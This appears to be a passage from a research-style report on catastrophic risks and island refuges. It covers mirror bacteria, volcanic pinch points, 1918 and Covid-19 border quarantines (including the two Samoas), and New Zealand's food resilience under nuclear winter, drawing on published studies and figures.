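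A mirror organism could reach an island by many routes, including birds, imported plants, dust and water, and a small number of cells might be enough. People would be exposed physically, and also through their dependence on crops and livestock if those died. The speed of its spread is the least certain part. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror organism, so it might grow slowly or lose out to ordinary bacteria. Adamala and colleagues considered this obstacle and did not think it was a reliable safeguard.

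Closing an island's harbour would therefore delay mirror bacteria at best, so an island that might escape an influenza pandemic could still be fully exposed to them. Lasting protection might require a shelter with filtered air, treated water and food grown inside. Some antibiotics might still work, but treating forests and soils would be far harder than treating patients.

The argument rests on experiments with mirror molecules, on immunology and on comparisons with invasive species. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out a worldwide invasion with lethal infections in many species, a weaker claim than predicting one. Researchers cannot test the organism itself without creating the hazard. If the warning is right, *g* and *e* would both be high and hard to reduce, and the best remaining option would be to keep *c* close to zero. Some disagreement remains about how much research this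 rules out. In *Mirror of the unknown* (2025), Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image proteins, defended work on mirror molecules and distinguished it from building living mirror cells.

### Moderate eruptions near infrastructure bottlenecks

Volcanologists rank eruptions from 0 to 8 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), where each of the higher steps means roughly ten times as much ejected material. Research on global catastrophe has understandably concentrated on the top of the scale. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* concludes that a magnitude 7 eruption would probably have catastrophic effects worldwide by disrupting the climate, food production, infrastructure and communication. *No Place to Hide?* notes that ash from the largest eruptions could blanket entire continents.

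Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, argue that eruptions of VEI 3 to 6 also deserve attention, because shipping lanes, flight paths and submarine cables now converge near active volcanoes. Their main evidence is a comparison of Pinatubo in the Philippines (1991, VEI 6) with Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland (2010, VEI 4). Pinatubo's eruption was 100 times larger, but its economic impact was about $740 million in 2021 prices. Eyjafjallajökull's ash blew towards continental Europe and closed airspace there, which cost the world economy about $5 billion. That was nearly seven times as much, because far more economic activity depended on what the eruption interrupted.

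This is good evidence that exposure can matter more than the size of a hazard when harm is measured in money. Pinatubo was worse when measured in deaths, because it killed hundreds of people, while Eyjafjallajökull's ash mostly stranded travellers. *Globally Critical Infrastructure* points out that weighing different kinds of loss is subjective and often political, so which eruption counts as worse depends partly on the measure chosen.

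Mani and colleagues identify seven "pinch points" where important systems lie close to volcanoes: Taiwan, the border between China and North Korea, the Luzon Strait, the Strait of Malacca, the Mediterranean, the North Atlantic and the Pacific Northwest. The Tatun volcanoes stand on the edge of Taipei, and an eruption there could cut power and transport to TSMC, which makes more than 90% of the most advanced computer chips. At least 17 submarine cables pass through the Luzon Strait. In 2006, an earthquake set off underwater landslides there that cut nine cables, and Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communication capacity. Repairs took eleven ships 49 days. An eruption could trigger similar landslides, and *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network* warns that volcanic processes can damage repaired infrastructure again months or years later.

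Mani and colleagues cite a model in which a VEI 6 eruption at Mount Rainier, near Seattle, closes airspace across the northern United States and parts of Canada. The modelled loss, the largest they cite, is up to $7.63 trillion of world output over five years. That would mean a severe recession for some countries, but it is less than 2% of what the world produces in that time. The paper defines global catastrophe loosely, as damage to human welfare on a global scale. To kill a tenth of humanity, a moderate eruption would have to set off much worse failures, for example in food supply, and the paper does not estimate how likely those are.

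### How connection enlarges exposure

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) extend the point about infrastructure to the "global system", the worldwide web of economic, social, political and cultural relations. They use "amplification" for the process by which a hazard causes a catastrophe much larger than its direct impact, and "vulnerability" for the property of the system that determines how large the catastrophe will be.

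Arnscheidt and colleagues discuss exposure mainly in a footnote, where they argue that in a global catastrophe it is hard to separate from vulnerability. The air network, for example, could be called a vulnerability, but it also turns local exposure to an epidemic into global exposure to a pandemic. They therefore define vulnerability broadly enough to include anything that can spread exposure in this way. This definition is reasonable for explaining why a catastrophe grows, but it gives analysts no separate place to record which communities the network does not reach.

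They identify three trends that make the system more vulnerable. The world is more interconnected, and annual air passengers doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion between 2000 and 2019. It is also less diverse, as food production increasingly relies on a few staple grains, companies and countries. And people rely more on technology that no one person fully understands.

Connection also protects people, because a region with a poor harvest can buy grain from elsewhere. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all fall. If each separate ladder has a 5% chance of falling in a year and the tied set has a 0.1% chance, tying them reduces the average number that fall each year from five to 0.1. But it also raises the chance that all 100 fall in the same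 year from practically zero to one in a thousand.

Tied ladders are clearly better for reducing ordinary losses. But if the concern is extinction, it may be worth leaving a few untied, even though the people on them will get less help when their ladder slips.

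## How well has isolation protected populations from pandemics?

Several Pacific islands cut themselves off in 1918, during an influenza pandemic that killed 50 to 100 million people worldwide. A century later, a few governments closed their borders against Covid-19 for up to two years. Both give some idea of how well isolation works and what happens when it ends.

### Maritime quarantine in 1918

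Most countries that tried to keep the influenza out by quarantining ships failed. According to *Back to the Future*, an account of lessons from the pandemic, they either acted after the virus had arrived or let in infected people who did not yet have symptoms.

McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, found records of border policy for 11 of the region's 25 island jurisdictions. Four had strict quarantine, with officials monitoring all passengers and crew for at least a day before anyone could disembark, and all four delayed the virus or kept it out. American Samoa required five days, and mainland Australia and Tasmania required seven. New Caledonia benefited from a seven-day quarantine that Australia imposed on ships leaving its own ports. Fiji and Tahiti released passengers who seemed healthy,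 and the virus got in.

| Place | Border control | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | None that was systematic | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

Quarantine can't explain the whole pattern. New Zealand had no systematic border control and still lost less than 1% of its people. Its death rate was about three times Australia's, and that comparison is probably a better guide to how much delay could help a country like New Zealand than any comparison with Tahiti. Death rates also varied widely among people exposed in the same place. *Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* reports death rates of 4.2% for Māori and 0.5% for New Zealanders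 of European descent.

McLeod and colleagues could not separate the effect of quarantine from the effects of earlier immunity, poverty or crowding, because the records are too limited. They doubt that remoteness alone protected the four, since the pandemic reached nearly all the other remote islands in the region. The only places they found with no reported arrival of the pandemic between 1918 and 1922 were the Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji.

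### The two Samoas

The best comparison is between American Samoa and Western Samoa, which lie less than 50 kilometres apart. Their people shared a religion and a culture, intermarried, and sailed back and forth for funerals and ceremonies. The US Navy governed American Samoa, and New Zealand had taken Western Samoa from Germany in 1914.

On 7 November 1918 the steamer *Talune* brought influenza from Auckland to Apia, the capital of Western Samoa. NZHistory's *Influenza in Samoa* reports that Fiji had quarantined the ship, but officials at Apia let sick passengers land. About 8,500 people in Western Samoa died, 22% of the population. American Samoa had about 8,000 inhabitants and no influenza deaths. At Western Samoa's rate it would have lost nearly 1,800 people.

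*Paradise Locked* (McLane, 2013) attributes the difference to how the two territories were governed. The commandant of American Samoa, John Poyer, read about the pandemic in newspapers and radio bulletins and ordered a quarantine at the end of October without waiting for instructions from Washington. The quarantine was first tested on 3 November, when a ship arrived from San Francisco after fourteen cases and one death at sea. Poyer's staff put the two people who were still ill in strict isolation, held the passengers bound for Western Samoa for five days, and kept everyone else on board. Nobody ashore caught the disease. On 23 November Poyer closed American Samoa to all vessels from Western Samoa.

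The Navy could guard the harbour but had too few people to watch the beaches, where a single canoe landing at night could have undone the quarantine. Samoan chiefs organised boat patrols that prevented landings and sent arrivals to the harbour. They still had the authority to do this because the Navy had ruled through them, whereas the Germans had largely ignored or absorbed the chiefs in the west. The quarantine was also easier to maintain because American Samoa received about 60 overseas ships a year and had no merchant community to fight the restrictions.

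Exposure explains only part of the gap in deaths, because Western Samoa was also short of food and medical care once the epidemic began. Its administrator, Robert Logan, did not accept an offer of help from American Samoa, so three doctors and almost thirty trained assistants remained idle nearby. Fewer of the sick might have died with their help. But the quarantine seems to be the only plausible reason the infection stayed out of American Samoa, since McLane finds no relevant difference in diet, climate or genes.

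### When influenza came later

No island could keep its quarantine forever. *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic* (Shanks and Brundage, 2012) looks at what happened when influenza later reached six places that had missed the main wave.

Two of them had mild epidemics. About 80% of New Caledonia's indigenous population fell ill with influenza in 1921, but only about one islander in 1,000 died. American Samoa had a similar death rate in 1926, when at least a quarter of the population fell ill. (McLeod and colleagues date the first arrival there to 1920, with no recorded deaths.) But epidemics on other islands were much deadlier. Influenza killed 3.8% of the people of Rotuma in 1927–28, 8.6% on Jaluit in 1931 and about 4% on Niue in 1944, a quarter of a century after the pandemic. These rates are many times higher than New Zealand's in 1918.

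One possible explanation is that the viruses differed. Shanks and Brundage think this is likely for American Samoa in 1926. This explanation fits New Caledonia less well, because Shanks, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The unusually diverse mortality patterns in the Pacific region*, treat the 1921 outbreak there as part of the same pandemic and think a single strain probably reached all the islands. That strain may have become milder by then, but there is little evidence either way.

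The other explanation is that the worst-hit islands had been too isolated. New Caledonia and American Samoa were colonial outposts that ships visited regularly, so their people had probably been exposed to a wider range of respiratory infections. Niue was about 3,000 kilometres from its administrators in New Zealand and had very few visitors until builders constructed an airfield there during the war. The evidence is weak, since nobody had laboratory tests for influenza in the 1920s and some of these deaths may have had other causes.

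Penman, Gupta and Shanks (2016), in *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*, used a mathematical model to study why first contact with outsiders was so deadly in the Pacific. Colonial writers had blamed inherited weakness. In the model, three new diseases reach an island of 1,000 people, then return 15 years later. Even without any genetic change, the first outbreak can kill at least a fifth of the population within three months and the second at most a twentieth. The model produces this result under a wider range of assumptions if a disease kills a smaller share of its victims once many people are immune. Immunity would be expected to have this effect because measles and smallpox are more severe in adults, and in a population with no immunity the adults all fall ill at the same time, leaving few people well enough to nurse the others or find food.

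Isolation can therefore lower a population's exposure for decades while making it more vulnerable to whatever eventually arrives.

### Which islands would make good refuges?

New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson (2020) tried to identify promising island refuges in advance in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*. They compared 20 sovereign island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, across nine domains covering location, population, resources and society. Australia ranked first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest well behind.

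*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021) combines 14 international indices into one score between 0 and 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. According to Newswise, the factors include education, military capability, vulnerability to climate change and health security.

Boyd and Wilson want to find places where a technological civilisation could survive a catastrophic pandemic, so they give credit for things like education that matter mostly after the borders have closed. Australia's score of 0.71 therefore doesn't mean that it has a 71% chance of keeping a pathogen out. American Samoa in 1918 would not have qualified for the ranking, because it had far too few people.

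The order also depends on which indices are included. If all 14 count equally, Australia's lead of 0.07 over New Zealand equals a difference of 0.98 on a single index (0.07 × 14). Removing one index on which Australia scored close to 1 and New Zealand close to 0 would nearly erase that lead, as would a few smaller changes in New Zealand's favour. Boyd and Wilson said in 2020 that the choice of metrics and weights needed refinement, and that they had not explored how quickly each country could close its borders. The same three countries led both rankings, which is mildly reassuring, but the same two people designed both.

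Covid-19 provided a rough test. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) lists official death rates up to January 2022 for the ten highest-scoring islands. New Zealand had about 1 death per 100,000 people. Trinidad and Tobago, also in the top ten, had 228, not far below the United States at 255. The top four islands (Australia, New Zealand, Iceland and Japan) all did well, so the score may be useful for identifying a few strong candidates, but ranking in the top ten did not guarantee a low death rate.

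### Open and closed refuges

Baum and Adams define a pandemic refuge as a place that provides safety or avoids significant harm from a pandemic. They distinguish *closed* refuges, which allow no interaction with the outside world, from *open* ones, which allow some. Closed refuges give the best protection from the pathogen, but open ones can keep trading and can help people elsewhere, which matters if the aim is to preserve civilisation as well as the refuge's inhabitants.

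Baum and Adams's two case studies, China and Western Australia, were both open, and neither is an island. Western Australia, a state covering the western third of Australia, kept its borders shut after the other states relaxed theirs in December 2021. Baum and Adams chose a date in January 2022 to show the difference. The figures are official totals since the start of the pandemic.

| Place, 18 January 2022 | Cases per 100,000 | Deaths per 100,000 |
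|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 48.81 | 0.34 |
| New Zealand | 306.79 | 1.08 |
| Victoria (Australia) | 7,152.82 | 25.48 |
| United States | 19,552.90 | 254.90 |

Official counts miss many infections. By one estimate, the true number in the United States was about five times the official figure. But Victoria's recorded case rate was almost 150 times Western Australia's, and differences in testing are very unlikely to explain that gap.

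Western Australia managed this while supplying more than half of Australia's exports. Mining, mostly of iron ore, made up 47% of its economy, and the state's output grew in 2019–20 while every other state's shrank. Tourism suffered because it requires people to enter the state, whereas ore can be exported without anyone coming ashore. An economy dependent on tourism would have found the same policy much harder to sustain.

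China is a more surprising case, because the pandemic began there and the country shares more than 22,000 kilometres of land border with 14 others. Its government relied on mass testing, quarantine and strict lockdowns to end each outbreak. When two people carrying the virus crossed from Myanmar, officials tested over 280,000 residents. China officially recorded 9 cases and 0.39 deaths per 100,000 people. Outside observers suspect that it under-reported deaths, but Baum and Adams don't think this changes the overall conclusion.

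The Chinese case shows why a refuge can succeed despite contact with the pathogen. What matters is whether each outbreak shrinks or grows. Let *R* be the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect under the controls in force. If *R* is below 1, one imported case leads on average to a total of

1 / (1 − *R*)

cases, including the first. With *R* at 0.6 that is 2.5 cases, so even 100 imported infections would produce only about 250 in a population of millions. If *R* is above 1, a single imported case can start an epidemic that keeps growing.

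By the same arithmetic, an open refuge can fail against a more infectious virus. If its controls block 80% of transmission, a virus that would otherwise have an *R* of 3 drops to 0.6 and dies out, but one that would have an *R* of 8 drops only to 1.6 and spreads. The Omicron variant, which appeared in late 2021, was much more infectious than earlier variants. Cases rose in Western Australia after it slightly relaxed its border rules in February 2022, and the state reopened on 2 March. Hong Kong had a deadly surge that spring, and Shanghai's lockdown was so strict that it caused food shortages. In a postscript written that April, Baum and Adams suggest that open refuges may not be viable against anything as infectious as Omicron.

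Their case studies can't show how often such attempts succeed, because they picked the two places with the lowest official case rates in their tables. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) covers 193 jurisdictions over 2020 and 2021. It compares their excess mortality, which is the number of deaths from all causes above what earlier trends predicted. The five places that explicitly tried to exclude or eliminate the virus (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) averaged −2.1 excess deaths per 100,000, and the rest averaged 166.5. Islands averaged 64.8, against 194.3 for non-islands.

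Among islands that imposed the tightest border restrictions, those that kept them longer had fewer excess deaths. There was no significant correlation for countries with land borders. The correlation for islands was also no longer significant when Boyd and colleagues controlled for government corruption, which they could do for only 19 islands. With so few islands, this may just mean that the data can't separate the effects of closed borders from those of competent government, since places that had one often had the other. McLane's account of Samoa raises the same difficulty.

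### What happened after the borders reopened?

Most of the isolated places had let the virus in by the end of 2022. *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared deaths in 34 countries with the number expected from the 2015–2019 trend. Its figures for four of the isolated places show how much of their early advantage lasted.

| Country | Excess deaths per 100,000, 2020–22 | Excess deaths per 100,000, 2020–24 |
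|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | −21 | −35 |
| Australia | 81 | 158 |
| Iceland | 113 | 233 |
| United States | 405 | 431 |

New Zealand kept its advantage. Australia's excess mortality nearly doubled in 2023 and 2024, so a good part of its early success came from postponing deaths, but its five-year total was still little more than a third of that in the United States. Iceland's excess mortality also doubled, although Boyd and colleagues class its policy as mitigation, not elimination.

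The estimates are sensitive to the baseline. Boyd and colleagues cite data in which New Zealand's cumulative excess mortality became positive in April 2023, while Chen and colleagues estimate that it was still negative at the end of 2024. *The shift of percent excess mortality from zero-COVID policy to living-with-COVID policy*, published in 2023, estimates that Australian deaths were 56% above normal at the peak of the first Omicron wave in January 2022. The 56% is probably too high, because the baseline is the 2016 to 2019 average, which isn't adjusted for a growing and ageing population.

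Isolation also wasn't the only way to keep deaths down. Denmark was not among the five places with an explicit elimination policy, and Chen and colleagues put its five-year total at −21, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Not every isolated place reopened smoothly, either. Taiwan had the lowest Covid-19 death rate of any country until about July 2021, according to *The Global COVID-19 Pandemic Experience*, but by the end of 2022 its annual rate was higher than in the United States or Britain. This was partly because many of the most vulnerable people in those two countries had already died.

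These places mostly delayed exposure rather than avoiding it. In the earlier formula *d* = *r* × *m*, delay can leave the share of people reached (*r*) unchanged and still save lives by lowering the death rate among them (*m*). Suppose 60% of a population will eventually catch a virus that kills 1% of those it infects before there is a vaccine and 0.1% afterwards. The virus will kill 600 people per 100,000 if it arrives before the vaccine, but 60 if it arrives after.

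The value of a delay depends on what changes during it. Western Australia waited until most people had vaccines, then decided that further isolation would do more harm than good. American Samoa had no vaccine in 1918, but the virus seems to have been milder by the time it arrived. Niue waited longer than either, but nothing had improved for its people by 1944. Baum and Adams call the problem of when and how to stop being a refuge the "refuge endgame", and say it needs more study. A refuge that can't develop a vaccine or get one from outside may never have a good time to reopen.

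### Would isolation work against a worse pandemic?

By the end of 2021, about 1.9% of confirmed Covid-19 cases had been fatal, compared with 11% for SARS in 2003 and an estimated 15% for smallpox. Baum and Adams think a deadlier pathogen would make refuges easier to maintain in one respect, because people would be more willing to accept the restrictions. Support for closed borders faded during Covid-19 partly because vaccines had made the disease less dangerous. But if a deadly pathogen got in, it could disable the people who run the quarantine.

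Silent spread is a more serious problem. A quarantine of five or seven days worked against influenza because infected people usually show symptoms within a few days. Covid-19 spreads before symptoms appear, and the successful refuges controlled it with 14-day quarantines and mass testing, which required them to know which disease to look for. In the "stealth" scenario, where a disease spreads for a long time without symptoms, Poyer would have had no newspaper reports to act on.

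Even with a warning, governments would have to act faster than in 1918. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* notes that ships then spent so long at sea that an outbreak on board had often ended before they arrived. By 2009, airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* describes timely quarantine as unrealistic for most of them. If infections abroad double every three days and travel continues as normal, the number of infected people arriving each day will grow about 25-fold while a government waits two weeks to close its border.

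Boyd and colleagues found no correlation between how early countries imposed their tightest restrictions and how many people died. This is weak evidence that speed doesn't matter, because they counted days from 1 January 2020 rather than from the first infected arrival, so a country that closed early but already had the virus would count as fast. If a pathogen could end a civilisation, a country that closed its border even one flight too late might not be protected. Matt Boyd told the NZ Herald that the International Health Regulations generally didn't support closing borders in a pandemic, but that they weren't based on the assumption of an existential threat.

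An attacker who wanted to reach everybody could bypass borders by releasing pathogens in Perth and Auckland as well as London, and remoteness would then offer little protection. Nick Wilson told the same newspaper that the worst case might be several engineered organisms released at once. Finding and suppressing outbreaks, as China did before Omicron, would be more useful than remoteness, although several unfamiliar diseases at once could overwhelm that effort. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) also lists infections carried by birds among the weaknesses of islands. Quarantining people does nothing against these or against mirror bacteria.

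The populations that a pandemic is least likely to reach may also be the ones it would harm most. Penman and colleagues think that the Pacific islands no longer face a greater risk of mass death from new diseases than other regions, because air travel has exposed them to the same infections as everyone else. But *Health Challenges of the Pacific Region* reports that Indigenous people in Pacific countries are two to five times over-represented among severe influenza cases, for reasons that researchers still dispute. For peoples who still have little contact with outsiders, the history of Rotuma and Niue is probably a better guide. They might escape a pandemic and then lose many lives to an ordinary infection that the first visitors bring.

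## Can islands escape a nuclear or volcanic winter?

A large nuclear war or volcanic eruption would probably reduce sunlight in every country to some degree, and an island could not prevent this by closing its harbours. Countries would differ in how much they cooled and in how long their people could manage without imports.

### Why some places would cool less

Burning cities release soot, and volcanoes release sulphur gases that form fine sulphate droplets. Either can cool the whole planet if enough reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the clouds. According to *Public health and nuclear winter*, no rain washes smoke out of the stratosphere, and little air passes between it and the layer below. The smoke therefore stays up for years, spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight. Sulphate mostly scatters sunlight, while soot absorbs it, which warms the air around it and can lift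 the soot higher. Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022), in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, expect soot from nuclear fires to have the more extreme effect on climate.

With less sunlight, the ground cools, less water evaporates and less rain falls. The growing season shortens, so some crops may not ripen. A nuclear war could also damage the ozone layer and let more ultraviolet light through, although *No Place to Hide?* reports disagreement over whether even small wars would do this or only the largest ones.

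The sea slows the cooling because water stores so much heat. Suppose the surface loses 10 watts of sunlight per square metre, and ignore every other flow of heat. The top 50 metres of the sea would take about a year to cool by 1.5°C, but the top two metres of soil would cool by the same amount in little more than a week. Wind carries some of the sea's warmth ashore, so islands and coasts cool less than the middle of a continent. The sea also recovers slowly. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) warns that temperature changes could persist for decades after the smoke has cleared.

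The Southern Hemisphere has more ocean than the Northern and no nuclear-armed countries, which matters because the hemisphere where the fires or eruption occur tends to lose more sunlight. Volcanoes are more evenly spread between the hemispheres, and about 40% of the eruptions in one ice-core record were southern. Distance from the equator also matters. *No Place to Hide?* cites a frost-depth study which found that a nuclear winter could damage most drinking-water infrastructure north of 25°N, roughly the latitude of Miami.

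### What happened to islands after Tambora?

Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted in April 1815. Europeans remembered 1816 as the year without a summer, and famines followed in parts of Europe, India and China. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* uses the eruption to test how islands fare when sunlight dims. It covers 31 islands, including Australia, each with an area of at least 25,000 square kilometres and a current population of at least 100,000.

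The researchers searched the literature on each island for unusual weather, damaged harvests and hunger between 1815 and 1817. They also compared monthly temperatures with the average for 1779 to 1808, using a climate reconstruction that combines model simulations with evidence such as tree rings and thermometer readings. They then compared 30 of the islands with places at the same latitude on the nearest continent, usually 100 and 1,000 kilometres inland.

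| Average cooling, 1815–18 (°C) | Islands | 100 km inland | 1,000 km inland |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 islands | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Northern Hemisphere | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Southern Hemisphere | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Islands cooled about 40% less than places deep inland. The difference between islands and sites 100 kilometres inland was smaller and, over all 30, not statistically significant. In the Southern Hemisphere, the sites 100 kilometres inland cooled slightly less than the islands. Being near the sea therefore seems to matter more than being on an island, and a coastal district of southern Africa might have done as well as an island.

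In 1816, the coldest year, islands in the Northern Hemisphere cooled by 0.49°C on average and those in the Southern Hemisphere by 0.23°C, although ice cores and models suggest that more of Tambora's sulphate was in the stratosphere over the south. The researchers think the north cooled more because it has more land, which fits the usual view that oceans moderate climate.

Evidence about food is much thinner. Information on food production exists for only 12 islands, eight of which had crop failures, poor harvests or rising prices. Four islands definitely suffered hunger: Great Britain, Ireland, Iceland and Newfoundland. They cooled by an average of 0.84°C in 1816, against 0.31°C for the rest. But Tasmania's crops suffered in a year that was only 0.28°C colder than usual, so a small drop in the annual average can hide damaging weather. New Zealand cooled by about 0.3°C and may have had poor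 harvests too, but nobody there left a written record.

The reconstruction had local data for only 16 of the 31 islands. For the others, its temperatures came mainly from the underlying climate model. The moderating effect of oceans is already built into that model, so the comparison partly tests the model against itself. An earlier eruption around 1809 and a period of low solar activity may also have contributed to the cold. Hunger depends on both harvests and who can afford food.

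Tambora's cooling was also small compared with that of the worst nuclear winters. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (Wilson, Payne and Boyd, 2023) cites modelling in which New Zealand cools by up to 5°C, about 16 times its cooling in 1816. And Tambora erupted before islanders ran tractors on imported diesel, so what happened then is some evidence of their physical exposure but almost none of their exposure through dependence today.

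### How much soot would rise?

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. With more than 5 teragrams (Tg) of soot, or 5 million tonnes, they expect mass food shortages in almost all countries, because livestock and fish could not make up for the lost crops.

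In their model, the losses vary by region. According to Wilson and colleagues, it predicts that New Zealand would lose 8% of its food energy from major crops and marine fish in the second year after a 5 Tg war, and 61% after a 150 Tg war. High-latitude regions are among the worst affected. *No Place to Hide?* reviews other studies in which the United States, Canada, Russia, China and much of Europe are at particular risk, while Australia, New Zealand, southern Africa and parts of South America do better.

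People could reduce the death toll by changing what they eat and grow. Pham and colleagues say the world's food stocks would last only a few months, but cold-tolerant potatoes, seaweed and sugar made from plant fibre could supply part of a diet. They think seaweed and sugar production could become substantial about six months after the catastrophe. Stocks might run out within three months, so people would need to prepare beforehand.

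All of these forecasts depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. In simplified form (the formula is an addition made here), the mass of that soot is

*S* = *A* × *F* × *e* × *h*

where *A* is the area burned, *F* is the mass of fuel that burns per unit of area, *e* is the soot produced per unit of fuel, and *h* is the share of the soot that rises high enough. If all four estimates behind a 150 Tg forecast were twice too high, the true figure would be about 9 Tg. That would be a very different war for New Zealand, though still above the level at which Xia and colleagues expect mass shortages.

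The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the whole chain from explosions to famine at the request of Congress and found large uncertainties in each of the four factors. Nobody has good maps of how much burnable material modern cities contain, and rubble may burn differently from standing buildings. If there is plenty of fuel and the weather allows it, separate fires can merge into a firestorm that drives smoke upwards. With less fuel, wind may instead push the fire along in a line, in which case *h* could be close to zero.

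The committee also thought that many past studies had assumed unrealistically large wars, with tens of thousands of warheads. It suggested four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, and considered it more likely that a country would use about half its arsenal than all of it. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies asked researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. But the committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the soot or cooling from any of its four scenarios. It also excluded radioactive fallout.

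Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot at high altitude would cool the planet. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that they disagree about whether that much soot would get there, and that their views tend to follow where they work. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while their critics at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design US nuclear weapons, mostly don't. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a credible first strike influences their judgement. He may be right, but the laboratories' possible bias isn't evidence of how high the smoke would rise, and he accepts that some of the criticism is sound.

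Later crop modelling can't settle how much soot to expect either, because it only estimates how crops might respond to a given amount. Firstpost describes a study that simulated ten years of maize growth under six scenarios, from 5 Tg of soot to between 150 and 165 Tg, and added the effects of ultraviolet light. A United Nations scientific panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

### Why is New Zealand at risk if it can grow enough food?

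Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who had earlier ranked islands as pandemic refuges, looked for islands that could survive a loss of sunlight and help rebuild civilisation elsewhere. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (2022), they first selected island nations that could still feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter. They then compared these nations on international indices of other sources of resilience, and examined New Zealand in detail. The most resilient were Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

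The five have different strengths. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu produce far more food than they need but have little manufacturing, so their people might survive without being able to sustain an industrial society. Iceland is the most doubtful choice. *No Place to Hide?* predicts a severe temperature shock there because it lies so far north, and in 1816 it cooled by 1.33°C, more than any other island in the Tambora study.

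New Zealand seems to have food to spare. Its food exports alone contain 3.9 times the energy that its 5.1 million people eat. If less sunlight destroys a share *s* of production, and a lack of fuel, fertiliser or spare parts then destroys a share *t* of what remains, the food it now exports would supply this multiple of the nation's needs:

3.9 × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *t*)

The table applies the formula to the four scenarios that Wilson and colleagues consider. The last two columns are this report's own calculations and exclude the food that New Zealanders already grow for themselves.

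| Scenario | Production lost to the climate | Exported food as a multiple of need | Further loss before it falls below need |
|---|---|---|---|
| War without a nuclear winter | 0% | 3.9 | 74% |
| Regional war, 5 Tg | 8% | 3.6 | 72% |
| Severe nuclear winter | 28% | 2.8 | 64% |
| Catastrophic nuclear winter, 150 Tg | 61% | 1.5 | 34% |

Even the worst winter would leave enough food if everything else kept working. But it would use up much of the surplus, so a diesel shortage that the country could survive in an ordinary year might then cause hunger. The 61% figure is uncertain because Wilson and colleagues apply an estimate for crops and fish to all food production, and grass for livestock may suffer less.

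The further losses could be large because most of the food New Zealand exports, by weight, is dairy produce such as milk powder. Milk must be collected from farms every day by lorry or train and taken to large factories for processing. If collection stopped, much of the milk might never leave the farm, even if the cows were healthy and had plenty of grass. New Zealand's farmers also import seeds, machinery parts, fertiliser and pesticides.

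Wilson and colleagues therefore asked whether frost-resistant crops could feed everyone. People can eat these crops without elaborate processing. The researchers used linear programming, a method for finding the lowest or highest value of a quantity within fixed limits, to calculate the smallest area of cropland needed. Each person had to receive at least 8,686 kilojoules of energy and 81 grams of protein a day, the amounts New Zealanders eat now.

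The combination that needed the least land was mostly wheat with some carrots, because a hectare of carrots yields about a third more energy than a hectare of wheat but only about half as much protein. We calculate from the study's yields that this diet would need roughly 115,000 hectares in a normal climate, which is less than 0.5% of New Zealand's area. If yields fell by 61%, it would need about 300,000 hectares.

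At current production levels, these crops would fall 26% short of the New Zealand population's needs after a war with no nuclear winter, and 71% short after a 150 Tg war. There is plenty of land, but farmers would need seed, fuel, working machinery and at least one growing season to grow more. People would also have some milk, meat and frost-sensitive crops, so a 71% shortfall doesn't mean that 71% of the country would starve. Wilson and colleagues want the government to work out before a war how it would fill the gap.

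Islands could run short of more than food. Boyd and Wilson describe parts of New Zealand's energy supply as precarious and find weaknesses in its ability to make essential components. They think failures in these systems could lead to rapid social breakdown if trade stopped or nearly stopped. Medicines are another weak point, since people with type 1 diabetes need insulin even when the harvest is good. Fertiliser may be less urgent than fuel, because *No Place to Hide?* reports that New Zealand makes its own nitrogen fertiliser and that the phosphorus already in its soils could last for years or decades.

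A war in the Northern Hemisphere could cut off these imports even if the weapons laboratories are right about the smoke. The dispute about nuclear winter therefore affects estimates of New Zealand's physical exposure, but not of its exposure through dependence on imports.

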